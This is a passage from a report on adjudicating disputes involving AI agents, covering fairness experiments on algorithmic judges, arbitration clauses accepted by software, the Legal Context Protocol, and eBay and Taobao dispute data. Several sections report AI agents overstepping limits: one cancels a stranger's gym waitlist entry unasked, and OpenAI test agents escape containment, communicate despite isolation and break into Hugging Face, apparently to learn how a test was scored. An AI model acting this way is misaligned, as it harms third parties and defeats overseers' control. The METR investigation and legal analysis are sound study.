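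Sela's *Can Computers Be Fair?* (2018) compared software with humans in online mediation and arbitration. According to Tsurel and colleagues, Sela's research showed that participants experienced more procedural justice when the final arbitrator was human.

Chen and colleagues measured that preference with much larger samples. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three short stories about a man who lost a case. In one, he went to arbitration for a refund on a $2,500 camera because he thought the lens was smudged. The others concerned bail and a prison sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. A second study, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

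| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, first study | Effect on rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| An outsider could follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, the hearing and the clearer reasoning together raised perceived fairness by 0.582 points, almost exactly the amount by which the algorithm had trailed a human. An algorithm that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human who offered neither, but less fair than a human who offered both. People rated the process as fairer with a hearing even when John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm.

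Participants rated the camera arbitration surprisingly low. It averaged about 3.6 with a human arbitrator, while bail decided by an algorithm averaged about 4.2. Perhaps people thought John deserved his refund, or disliked the terms that forced him into arbitration. The results don't show which, but many disputes about agents' purchases will resemble the camera case more than the bail case, and replacing the AI judge with a person might not do much to make them seem fair.

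Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, beliefs about the judge's understanding of John for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether he had a voice for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, evidence that an AI judge is accurate could narrow the gap. The participants were reading about somebody else's loss, and people who have lost their own money may react differently.

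A successor study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested adding a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Across two experiments with 7,651 people, covering sentencing, bail and arbitration, this closed the fairness gap between human and AI judges even when the human barely reviewed anything. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), an earlier study of government decisions such as school admissions, found that people rated high human involvement fairest, so the amount of review may matter more in some settings.

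Chen and colleagues' 2026 result points to a danger they call "human-washing". A platform could employ one person to approve hundreds of AI rulings a day and make its process seem fairer without changing any outcome. These experiments are good evidence about which procedures people will accept, but a procedure can do well in them and still fail most of the tests in the first table.

### A rough ruling or none

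Hearings, reasons and appeals take people's time. If an arbitrator charges $150 an hour, listening to the parties for fifteen minutes and writing for another fifteen costs $75, which is more than a $60 claim is worth. Online dispute resolution, the handling of complaints through a website or app, developed in the 1990s because of this problem. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2026) recount in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that courts and the alternatives then available were usually impractical for small disputes between people far apart. AI can be faster still. Horton describes a 2019 loan dispute in Hangzhou, China, in which an AI system questioned the parties, analysed their evidence and ruled within thirty minutes.

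According to *Legitimacy and Online Proceedings*, remote written exchanges make courts easier to reach but may also leave people feeling that the court treated them less well.

Supporters of cheap forums can reply that without them, claimants would usually get nothing. Suppose 100 people have good claims for $60. A free forum that is right 75 per cent of the time would compensate 75 of them. A court that is right 95 per cent of the time but costs $200 to use would compensate nobody, because nobody would file. Defenders of arbitration have long made this argument about low-value claims.

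More procedure does not always help the weaker side, either. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026) note that only one side now has a lawyer in most American civil cases. They argue that courts which actively manage such cases, using tools borrowed from bureaucracies, will often be more accurate and efficient than courts that leave the two sides to argue the case themselves. They think some of these methods may violate the constitutional right to due process, but that the Constitution may require others.

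The objection to cheap forums is that a company may design them to favour itself. The figure of 75 per cent assumes that the designer wanted accurate rulings, but a company that writes the rules can choose short deadlines, a complaint form with no room for the customer's best evidence, and adjudicators who tend to agree with it. Horton points out that arbitration is private and often ends without written reasons, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a forum is right 75 per cent of the time or 40. An AI judge that cannot explain its rulings would face serious objections in court but would seem fairly normal in arbitration. If the company's contract also bars customers from going to court, they have nowhere else to take their complaints and no other rulings to compare with the forum's.

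Both arguments seem right, and much depends on whether the cheap ruling is final. A chargeback decision can be rough without doing much damage, because the buyer and the merchant may still sue each other. That option has some value for a $580 claim but almost none for a $60 one, because the cost of suing, which made the cheap forum necessary, also prevents anyone from challenging its decision.

Small claims therefore need a check that does not depend on each loser's persistence. Independent adjudicators could carefully rehear a random sample of rulings. If a forum issues 100,000 rulings a year, rehearing 500 of them at $200 each would cost $100,000, or one dollar per ruling. This would estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often the forum agrees with careful adjudicators, and it could show whether the disagreements mostly favour one side. The company running the forum has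 little reason to pay for this voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

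## Who has authority to judge: arbitrators, courts and investigators

A statute can give a regulator the power to order a company to audit its complaint system. A court's authority also comes from law, so it can summon a company that never agreed to appear. An arbitrator has authority only over the parties who agree to grant it. AI agents complicate both arbitration and litigation, because software may have accepted the clause that gives the arbitrator authority, and a court can act only if somebody brings a claim that existing law recognises.

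### Can an agent agree to arbitration?

Suppose that when the bakery owner's agent accepted the substitute flour, it also accepted the wholesaler's standard terms, and clause 19 requires all disputes to go to arbitration. The owner has never seen that clause. She sues in her local court, and the wholesaler asks the judge to send her to an arbitrator instead.

Section 2 of the US Federal Arbitration Act makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract enforceable, signed or not, except on grounds that would defeat any contract. The New York Convention of 1958, the treaty under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, also requires a written agreement. Its definition covers agreements that the parties signed or made in an exchange of letters or telegrams, but UNCITRAL recommended in 2006 that courts not treat this list as complete. The owner is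 therefore unlikely to win by arguing that Clause 19, which is in an electronic document, is not in writing.

She could argue instead that she never agreed to it. American courts usually ask whether a website gave the buyer reasonably clear notice of its terms and whether the buyer did something that plainly showed acceptance. With a human shopper, a judge can look at the screen and consider what a person would have noticed, but the bakery's agent may never have displayed a screen. FBT Gibbons observes that agents spread browsing, reviewing and clicking over time and across layers of software. The owner set up her agent in the spring and typed her instruction on a Tuesday, and the agent accepted the terms a minute later without any person having considered clause 19.

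The wholesaler has a good reply. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form contracts and makes no exception for arbitration clauses. Courts routinely enforce these clauses against human shoppers, who seldom read them either. If the owner could keep the price her agent accepted and disown the clauses she dislikes, buyers who use agents would get better terms than buyers who shop for themselves.

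It may still matter whether an agent's permission to buy flour includes permission to agree to arbitrate disputes instead of going to court. Legal systems differ on this even when the agent is human. Swiss law requires an agent to have special authority before accepting arbitration for a principal. Kentucky's highest court adopted a similar rule after relatives with powers of attorney signed arbitration agreements for two nursing-home residents. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017) because it treated arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. An American state therefore probably could not require AI agents to have explicit permission only for arbitration clauses, but the bakery's owner could still argue that her agent exceeded its authority under rules that apply to every contract.

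A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In a 2020 Singapore case, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a customer's trading software to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine wanted to undo the trades as a mistake. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* explains that Quoine argued the software was more than a tool, so its knowledge would count as its user's. The court looked instead at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for a language model that reads a contract clause for the first time in the middle of a task, since no programmer had any view about that clause.

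A principal who learns what an agent agreed to and keeps the benefit may have ratified the deal, which means consenting to it after the fact. But the principal normally has to know the important facts first. If an agent buys flour for a bakery under a contract with an arbitration clause, using the flour does not show that the bakery's owner knew about the clause.

An American court would probably hold a business to clause 19 if the business let its agent buy on sellers' standard terms. This is less certain for consumers, especially in Europe, where EU law lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among the terms that may be unfair. American courts also normally decide for themselves whether the parties formed an agreement at all, so a dispute over $580 of flour might need a court hearing before it could go to arbitration.

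In ADRP, Stone tries to avoid this problem by having the principal sign an "arbitration mandate" when first deploying the agent. The mandate sets out the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A person's signature is better evidence of consent than a click by software. However, the principal would be signing before knowing who the seller was or what might go wrong, and might read the mandate no more closely than the other setup screens.

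### The Legal Context Protocol

In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (April 2026), Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expect courts to handle disputes over AI agents' transactions badly. According to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they think the market is unlikely to supply the rules and records that agentic commerce lacks. Courts and regulators would then apply doctrines designed for human dealings, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They would prefer that the companies building agentic commerce design the legal arrangements deliberately, together with institutions that support it.

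The two authors also discussed the paper on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast. Their topics included class actions over a single error that agents repeat in thousands or millions of transactions, and the growing importance of arbitration as commerce moves to irreversible payments, such as some in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). The second point seems right, because a buyer who cannot get a chargeback needs somebody with the power to order the seller to repay.

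The prediction about courts is less convincing. A small-claims tribunal decided the Air Canada chatbot case without great difficulty, and Hoffman notes that courts have always adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time. Court rulings are also public, so later judges can follow or correct them, whereas arbitration awards are mostly private and bind only the parties. If arbitrators decided most disputes about agents, the results could be just as fragmented and less visible to the public.

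On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra Ledger, a technology company, launched the Legal Context Protocol, a free standard for attaching legal terms to an agent's transaction. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains the main steps. Before paying, the agent fetches the terms for that transaction and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one word. If this matches the fingerprint the seller quoted and the agent accepts the terms, the agent pays, and the fingerprint goes into the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy to show which terms applied, without relying on the other's files.

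A draft of the Legal Context Protocol from before the launch has four levels, which a seller can choose according to the stakes. For the bakery they would work like this:

| Level | What happens | What it would show about the flour order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The wholesaler posts its terms at a standard web address, and the agent goes ahead with the purchase | The terms were available; going ahead counts as implied consent |
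| 2. Provable | The transaction record includes the terms' fingerprint | Clause 19 was in the terms on that day, in those words |
| 3. Signed | The agent digitally signs the terms | Someone or something with the agent's key accepted them |
| 4. Integrated | The terms include links to dispute resolution and other services | Where a dispute should go and which law governs it |

At the fourth level, the seller's file can name a dispute-resolution method, a jurisdiction and a contact. This would settle one common argument, because the wholesaler could not quietly add clause 19 after the flour arrived. If agents can find terms easily, the owner could also tell her agent before the sale to reject any seller that requires arbitration.

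The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes it possible to prove what the agreement was. The Legal Context Protocol's own documentation goes further on the third level, claiming that a buyer whose agent has signed cannot later deny consent, because a signature exists. That does not follow. The signature proves that the agent's key accepted clause 19, but the buyer can admit this and still deny that she authorized the agent to accept it. The documentation also notes that American courts generally enforce a choice of forum if it is fundamentally fair, free of fraud and reasonably communicated. A fingerprint cannot prove any of those things, or show what "the usual flour" meant.

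The AAA also has a commercial interest, since it sells arbitration. McCormack helped write the April paper and, with David Fisher, who runs Integra Ledger, the white paper behind the Legal Context Protocol, *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026). The protocol lets sellers name any dispute service, and its founders plan to hand control to a neutral foundation. But Integra's own implementation connects disputes to the AAA, and Integra advertises in its documentation that AAA awards are enforceable in over 170 countries. Under the New York Convention, a court in any of them may still refuse to enforce an award if there was no valid agreement to arbitrate, so the owner could raise the argument about her agent's authority again after losing.

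### When one side chooses the arbitrator

Some evidence supports the objection that arbitration favours companies that use it repeatedly. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Alexander Colvin of Cornell University examined 3,945 American Arbitration Association cases under employer-set arbitration procedures. Employees won less often and received less money against employers that had several cases, and also when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer.

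Colvin pointed out that large employers might do better because they have more resources and experience. They might also settle the claims they expect to lose. These explanations fit the first result better than the second, since a large employer has the same lawyers and experience whichever arbitrator hears the case. Still, the second result does not prove that arbitrators favoured their repeat customers, because employers may learn which arbitrators already tend to agree with them and choose those arbitrators again.

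The National Arbitration Forum was a worse case. It handled large numbers of consumer debt claims until 2009, when Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding financial ties to the debt-collection industry. The Forum agreed to stop taking consumer arbitrations. Disclosure rules and independent appointment of arbitrators can reduce such risks, but only if customers can see who is paying whom.

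The objection is weaker between two businesses that both trade often, such as a supermarket and a wholesaler, because both may return to the same arbitrators. It is stronger for someone using a shopping agent at home, because the agent's seller might choose the forum for a million users at once. The low cost of arbitration is a good reason to offer it, but does not justify making customers give up the alternatives before anything has gone wrong.

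### The person on the gym's waiting list

Even a well-drafted arbitration clause would not have helped the person whom Andrew's agent removed from the gym's waiting list. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew was fourth in the queue and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's entry as a test, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The other person would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody seems to have told them.

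Andrew may have had contracts with the gym and with Anthropic, and the gym may have had contracts with its software supplier and with the person who lost the place. Even if all of these contained arbitration clauses, none would normally cover that person's claim against Andrew or Anthropic. The person's own membership terms might govern only a complaint against the gym. American courts sometimes hold people to arbitration agreements they never signed, for example when they claim a benefit under the contract, but this person would not be relying on anybody else's contract. The Legal Context Protocol would not help either, since it attaches terms to a payment and this person was not part of one.

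Andrew and the stranger could agree after the event to arbitrate. But they would first have to find each other, and Andrew knows the stranger only as a string of letters and numbers in the booking system.

A court can hear the claim without anyone's agreement, but the claimant still needs a respondent and a legal basis. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, listed the possible respondents as the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Delaney thought liability would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* says that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do, but Andrew was a private individual.

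What Andrew authorised is also disputed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, described the removal as an unintended way of achieving what the user had asked for. According to The Next Web, the agent cancelled the other person's entry before Andrew asked to move up. If so, he would look less careless, and the developer and the designer of the agent software would have more to explain. A court might well find no loss that it could compensate, because the other person lost first place in a queue, which might never have led to a place in the class.

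### What reaches the American courts

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) gives some idea of which AI disputes judges see. Yu and Hutson searched a US government database for written federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727 by 25 April 2026 and kept the 559 in which AI was central. GPT-5, a language model, did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human readers on a random sample of 50.

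| Main subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the legal process itself, such as a litigant's AI-written filing | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Without the first group, 342 opinions remain. The plaintiffs were individuals in 150 of them and companies in 138, and the defendants were companies in 265. Thirty-seven were class actions. Only 38 opinions were mainly about harmful conduct, the category closest to the stranger's claim, and these could involve any kind of AI, including a system for monitoring railway tracks.

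Yu and Hutson conclude that many claims end before a judge considers whether the AI caused any harm. A defendant may argue that the plaintiff has no standing, meaning no concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy, or that an arbitration clause sends the dispute elsewhere. In *Force v. Facebook*, the court applied a statute that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts, so it never examined what Facebook's recommendation algorithm had done. Yu and Hutson's conclusion that standing and arbitration "often" end claims is plausible, but they did not count the arguments that litigants raised, so they give no percentage.

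They also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. About a quarter of the incidents (261) concerned safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear equivalent among the court opinions. Part of the gap arises because courts sort disputes by legal claim, while the database sorts incidents by what went wrong. Federal opinions also leave out settlements, disputes that went straight to arbitration, and state court cases, which include many ordinary contract and negligence claims.

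### California's case against OpenAI

One of the most prominent cases about AI agents is in a state court. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and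 alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

The attorney general sues on behalf of the people of California, so he doesn't need a contract with OpenAI or an injury of his own. Four non-profit organisations suing under the same law are in a weaker position. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders against five AI developers, including OpenAI. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, and the developers will probably argue that these organisations did not.

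Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged practices and make the defendants give up any profits from them, repay improperly obtained money, and each pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledged to the state more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, which would barely matter to OpenAI. If each customer who relied on a misleading statement counted as a separate violation, the total could be far larger. The state is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover them.

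OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, some of them independent. The case is at its first stage, and no judge has ruled on whether the complaint's allegations are true or whether the nuisance claim fits this kind of conduct.

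The state's difficulty in getting information may be the most useful lesson so far for other claimants, because a private claimant would start with fewer means of getting it. Bonta served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### An investigation by invitation

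METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already seen far more than that, because OpenAI had invited it in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and joined them under contract. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

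Their inquiry shows how much outsiders can establish with good access. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders wanted the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. An adjudicator deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen would want to know which account was right.

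The investigators had no power to compel answers or to award Hugging Face anything. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these agents were often unreliable.

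In a blog post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement with OpenAI left out. The investigators did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. These omissions matter for liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers liable regardless of fault if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. METR's inquiry therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

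METR itself wants later investigations to go further by examining whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

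A government could give investigators the power to demand records without making them judges. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can issue subpoenas but cannot order compensation, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An equivalent body for AI agents could investigate without being invited. Its findings could help prevent future accidents, but under the same rule, claimants would have to prove their cases with other evidence.

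### What mediation could add

Hugging Face and OpenAI might also want things that a judgment would not easily provide, such as a promise of immediate warning if there is another incident. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* uses their case to argue for mediation. JAMS is a private company that sells mediation and arbitration, so it has the same kind of interest as the AAA. It argues that litigation suits disputes with a clear chain of causes, a respondent under pressure to explain itself fully, and a loss that money can repair. An incident involving two companies' systems may have none of these. Only a few engineers on each side may understand what happened, and each company will describe its own decisions favourably.

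JAMS proposes joint technical sessions, in which engineers from both companies work with neutral experts until they have an account both sides trust. Trade secrets would stay out of the public record. The companies could then sign enforceable commitments on testing models, notifying each other when one company's systems reach the other's, and giving legitimate defenders access to capable AI tools during an attack. JAMS expects this to be faster than a lawsuit and less damaging to companies that will need each other's help again.

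The proposal makes sense where both sides want to prevent a repeat and already accept most of the facts. It is less promising where one side is hiding something, because a mediator cannot force a company to produce its logs. JAMS says that any authoritative finding the public needs has to come from a court, a regulator or an independent investigation. It also concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, compulsory reports to regulators or the rights of people who did not take part. For example, Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Those customers would not be bound by a settlement between the two companies, but they might never learn what the engineers had agreed about how the incident happened.

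## What e-commerce platforms' dispute data show

Too few disputes over AI agents have reached a court, an arbitrator or a mediator to show how well anyone decides them. Online marketplaces have much more experience with small disputes between strangers. By the mid-2010s, eBay was handling over 60 million a year. A newer count is hard to find, although eBay still publishes statistics on how it polices its listings, as in its *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026).

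### From message to ruling on eBay

The two most common complaints on eBay are that an item never arrived and that it differed significantly from its listing. According to Tsurel and colleagues, eBay first advises the buyer and seller to contact each other. If that fails, one of them escalates the dispute to eBay's Resolution Center, and eBay decides it if they don't agree within a few more days.

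Software handles the simplest eBay disputes. When one buyer complained about a missing parcel and tracking showed no movement, the system automatically ruled for the buyer. Harder cases go to a person whom eBay calls an arbitrator, though this is not arbitration in the legal sense. The arbitrator follows a decision tree, reads the messages between the two sides and can look up both accounts' histories. Some cases take so long that an arbitrator resolves only a handful an hour. Either side may appeal, and eBay may reopen a case itself.

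In one case that needed a human arbitrator, a buyer complained that a handbag listed as large was really medium, as shops that sold the same bag had told her. But the seller had put the exact measurements in the listing, so the arbitrator ruled that the buyer was responsible for her assumption about the size.

The bakery's owner would probably lose to the flour wholesaler for the same reason. eBay's arbitrators compare an item with its listing and have no reason to consider what a buyer told her software. The company that sold the owner her agent is also not a party to the sale, so a marketplace could copy eBay's whole procedure and still never consider her best complaint.

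### What predicted the winner

Tsurel and colleagues studied disputes involving buyers on eBay's American site between 2010 and 2019. They kept only cases in which an arbitrator actively ruled for one side, and sellers won about 60 per cent of these. eBay has more than 40 ways to close a dispute, and the study left out settlements, withdrawn complaints and technical rulings, such as those against a party who never replied. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often sellers win across all complaints.

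This selection can make it look as though sellers win most disputes when most buyers get their money back. Suppose 100 buyers complain. Fifty sellers refund the money immediately, and another 20 never answer and lose by default. Arbitrators rule on the remaining 30 and find for the seller in 18. Sellers win 60 per cent of these rulings, although 82 of the 100 buyers get their money back. A company that publishes only how often customers win contested claims against its shopping agent would leave out the claims settled by refund or default, which make up 70 of the 100 in this example.

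The researchers gave their program 937 facts about each case and measured its performance mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that the program rates the seller's prospects higher in a randomly chosen case that the seller won than in a randomly chosen case that the buyer won. Their best program scored 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

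Which side escalated first correlated more strongly with the result than any other single factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Predicting the result from that fact alone gave an AUC of 0.79. In one illustrative case, escalating first counted in the buyer's favour. Perhaps people escalate when they have good evidence, or perhaps eBay's procedure helps whoever acts first; the data do not show which. If escalation is informative because it takes effort, it may become much less so once AI agents file complaints for their users with almost no effort.

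Facts about sellers gave an AUC of 0.85, facts about buyers 0.64, and the text of the messages 0.70. The program's success therefore depended heavily on account data that only eBay holds, and much less on the two sides' arguments. Sellers in the data had taken part in 11 times as many transactions as buyers on average, so eBay knew far more about them. The company behind a popular AI agent would have an even longer record, while the person complaining about the agent might have none.

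It was also more accurate in cases with fewer appeals, at 96 per cent with none, 88 per cent after one and 80 per cent after two. In many of the appealed cases, a second arbitrator had reversed the first, sometimes because of new information. eBay's human arbitrators may therefore disagree in hard cases more often than their team leader expected.

### The empty box and an agent's past

The BlackBerry buyer had sent the seller photographs of the empty box, but these did not prove that it had arrived empty. The seller had been on eBay for more than 12 years and involved in over 2,000 disputes. The arbitrator relied on the buyer's eight similar complaints and wrote that eBay could "no longer cover this buyer due to their fraud risk".

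The reasoning has gaps. eBay had not yet decided the complaints, so they were still only allegations. A thief on the buyer's delivery route would have produced the same pattern. The numbers also mean little unless we know how many things the buyer had bought. Similarly, a busy shop may make hundreds of thousands of sales, so the seller's 2,000 disputes could be a small share of its total.

There is a better case for counting an AI agent's record against it than a person's. Courts are wary of treating past wrongdoing as evidence of new wrongdoing, partly because people change. But copies of the same software with the same settings tend to behave alike, so 40 earlier complaints that a shopping agent accepted substitutes without asking are closer to test results than to a bad reputation.

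However, an agent's record can show that a fault exists without showing that it caused this loss. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts a substitute in one order out of 200, and users who have forgotten their own instructions complain about another one in 200. Half of the complaints are then mistaken, and the adjudicator cannot tell from the agent's history whether this is one of them. The developer may also have changed the model since the earlier complaints, or the deployer may have given it different instructions. An agent's record seems fair to use if it covers the same version doing the same kind of task, includes the number of tasks that went well, and is available to both sides. The owner's history of complaints should count on the same terms.

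### Taobao's volunteer jurors

In 2012 Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the marketplace Taobao, opened the Taobao Public Jury to let users make such decisions. A former employee who helped design it told Liu, in *You Be the Judge*, that the company did this mainly because the disputes were difficult, not because there were so many. The company thought involving users would be fairer than deciding everything itself.

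If a seller refused a refund, the buyer could choose whether Taobao's staff or the jury decided the case. Jurors had to have been registered users for over a year, have a good credit history, and pass an exam. They weren't paid, but they earned ten experience points for each case of this kind, whichever way they voted. Some newer services instead make jurors stake money on agreeing with the majority.

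Kwan, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, analysed the jury's records from June 2016 to February 2018. They count 618,329 cases in one place and more than 630,000 in another, with about 155,500 jurors and 6.2 million votes. For part of this period, the first side to get seven votes won, and half of the cases finished within 73 minutes of reaching the jury. Taobao's own staff took three or four days. When the rule required 16 votes, the jury's median time was 22 hours.

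Sellers complained that most jurors were buyers and would favour other buyers. Kwan and colleagues could compare seller and buyer jurors who had voted on the same dispute with the same evidence, because Taobao sorted cases into random batches, sent the batches to random groups of jurors and shuffled the order. Comparing all the votes of each group would not have settled the complaint, since the two groups might have judged different cases. Jurors could skip a case, but Taobao said they rarely did.

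Seller jurors were about four percentage points more likely to vote for the seller, or roughly 10 per cent likelier, since only about 40 per cent of all votes went to sellers. The gap was about a third larger in cases where the early votes were close. Taobao also showed returning jurors how their last cases had ended, and the gap grew after they saw their own side lose. It widened by about six points if the majority had ruled against a juror's side in two more cases out of ten than the juror had. The feedback seems to have made jurors more partisan, though Taobao may have meant it to inform them.

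None of this shows which group was right, and neither does the fact that buyers did better before this jury while sellers did better before eBay's arbitrators. An interviewee in *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, thought buyers got more votes because "there is almost always a reason for a complaint". The two platforms also sent different kinds of cases to a ruling.

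### Experience and larger panels

Jurors with no experience showed a gap of 23 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues report that it shrank by 95 per cent, to about 1.3 points, at the median level of experience. Individual jurors became less biased as they judged more cases, so the departure of more biased jurors could only partly explain the improvement. But the median was calculated across votes, and the juror who cast the median vote had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had judged three during the study. By the same formula, a juror with that little experience would still show a gap of about 14 points.

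The jury worked as well as it did because the most active 1 per cent of jurors, all volunteers, cast over 70 per cent of the votes. A new jury for disputes about AI agents would start with novices instead, perhaps divided between people who use agents and people who sell to them.

To find out how often the bias changed a verdict, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury's work. They did not know what an unbiased juror would decide, so they tried both extremes. Under the seven-vote rule, the bias changed 0.3 per cent of verdicts if only sellers were biased and 2.2 per cent if only buyers were. The effect was small because experienced jurors cast most votes and most cases were not close. With a larger share of close cases, the 2.2 per cent rose to 3.1 per cent. Disputes over what "the usual flour" meant would probably be closer than the average complaint about a parcel.

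They then simulated changes to the seven-vote rule. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the number of verdicts affected by bias.

| Change | If only sellers are biased | If only buyers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Require 16 votes to win | −5% | −17% |
| Send close cases only to experienced jurors | −71% | −41% |
| Send close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to novices | −63% | −39% |
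| Have novices cast the first five votes | +10% | +54% |
| Recruit twice as many new jurors | +15% | +17% |

Larger panels helped little because the most experienced jurors responded first. During the seven-vote period, the average first voter had about 243,000 experience points, and the average thirteenth voter had about 76,000. The work more than doubled when the requirement rose from seven votes to 16, but many of the extra votes came from people with less practice and more bias.

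Sending close cases to experienced jurors worked much better. Five jurors vote first on every case. If they split three to two, as they did in about 18 per cent of cases, only jurors with at least 54,600 points cast the remaining votes. Novices can practise on the cases where the first five agree. A forum for agent disputes could copy this easily, as long as it had some experienced jurors.

These results concern one kind of bias, not accuracy. Parties appealed fewer than 100 of the more than 600,000 rulings, which might mean that they were satisfied or that they thought an appeal was not worth the effort.

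It is unclear whether Taobao has closed its jury or, if so, why. Liu writes that the main site used the jury widely by 2020 and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, now uses it often. Lin (2025) reports in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* that Taobao's dispute systems broadly continue. Two similar bodies had clearer reasons for closing. According to Lin, eBay's Community Court ran short of jurors. A jury that heard disputed medical claims for Xianghubao, a mutual-aid scheme linked to Alibaba, ended with the scheme in 2022 as government policy tightened.

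### What user juries notice and miss

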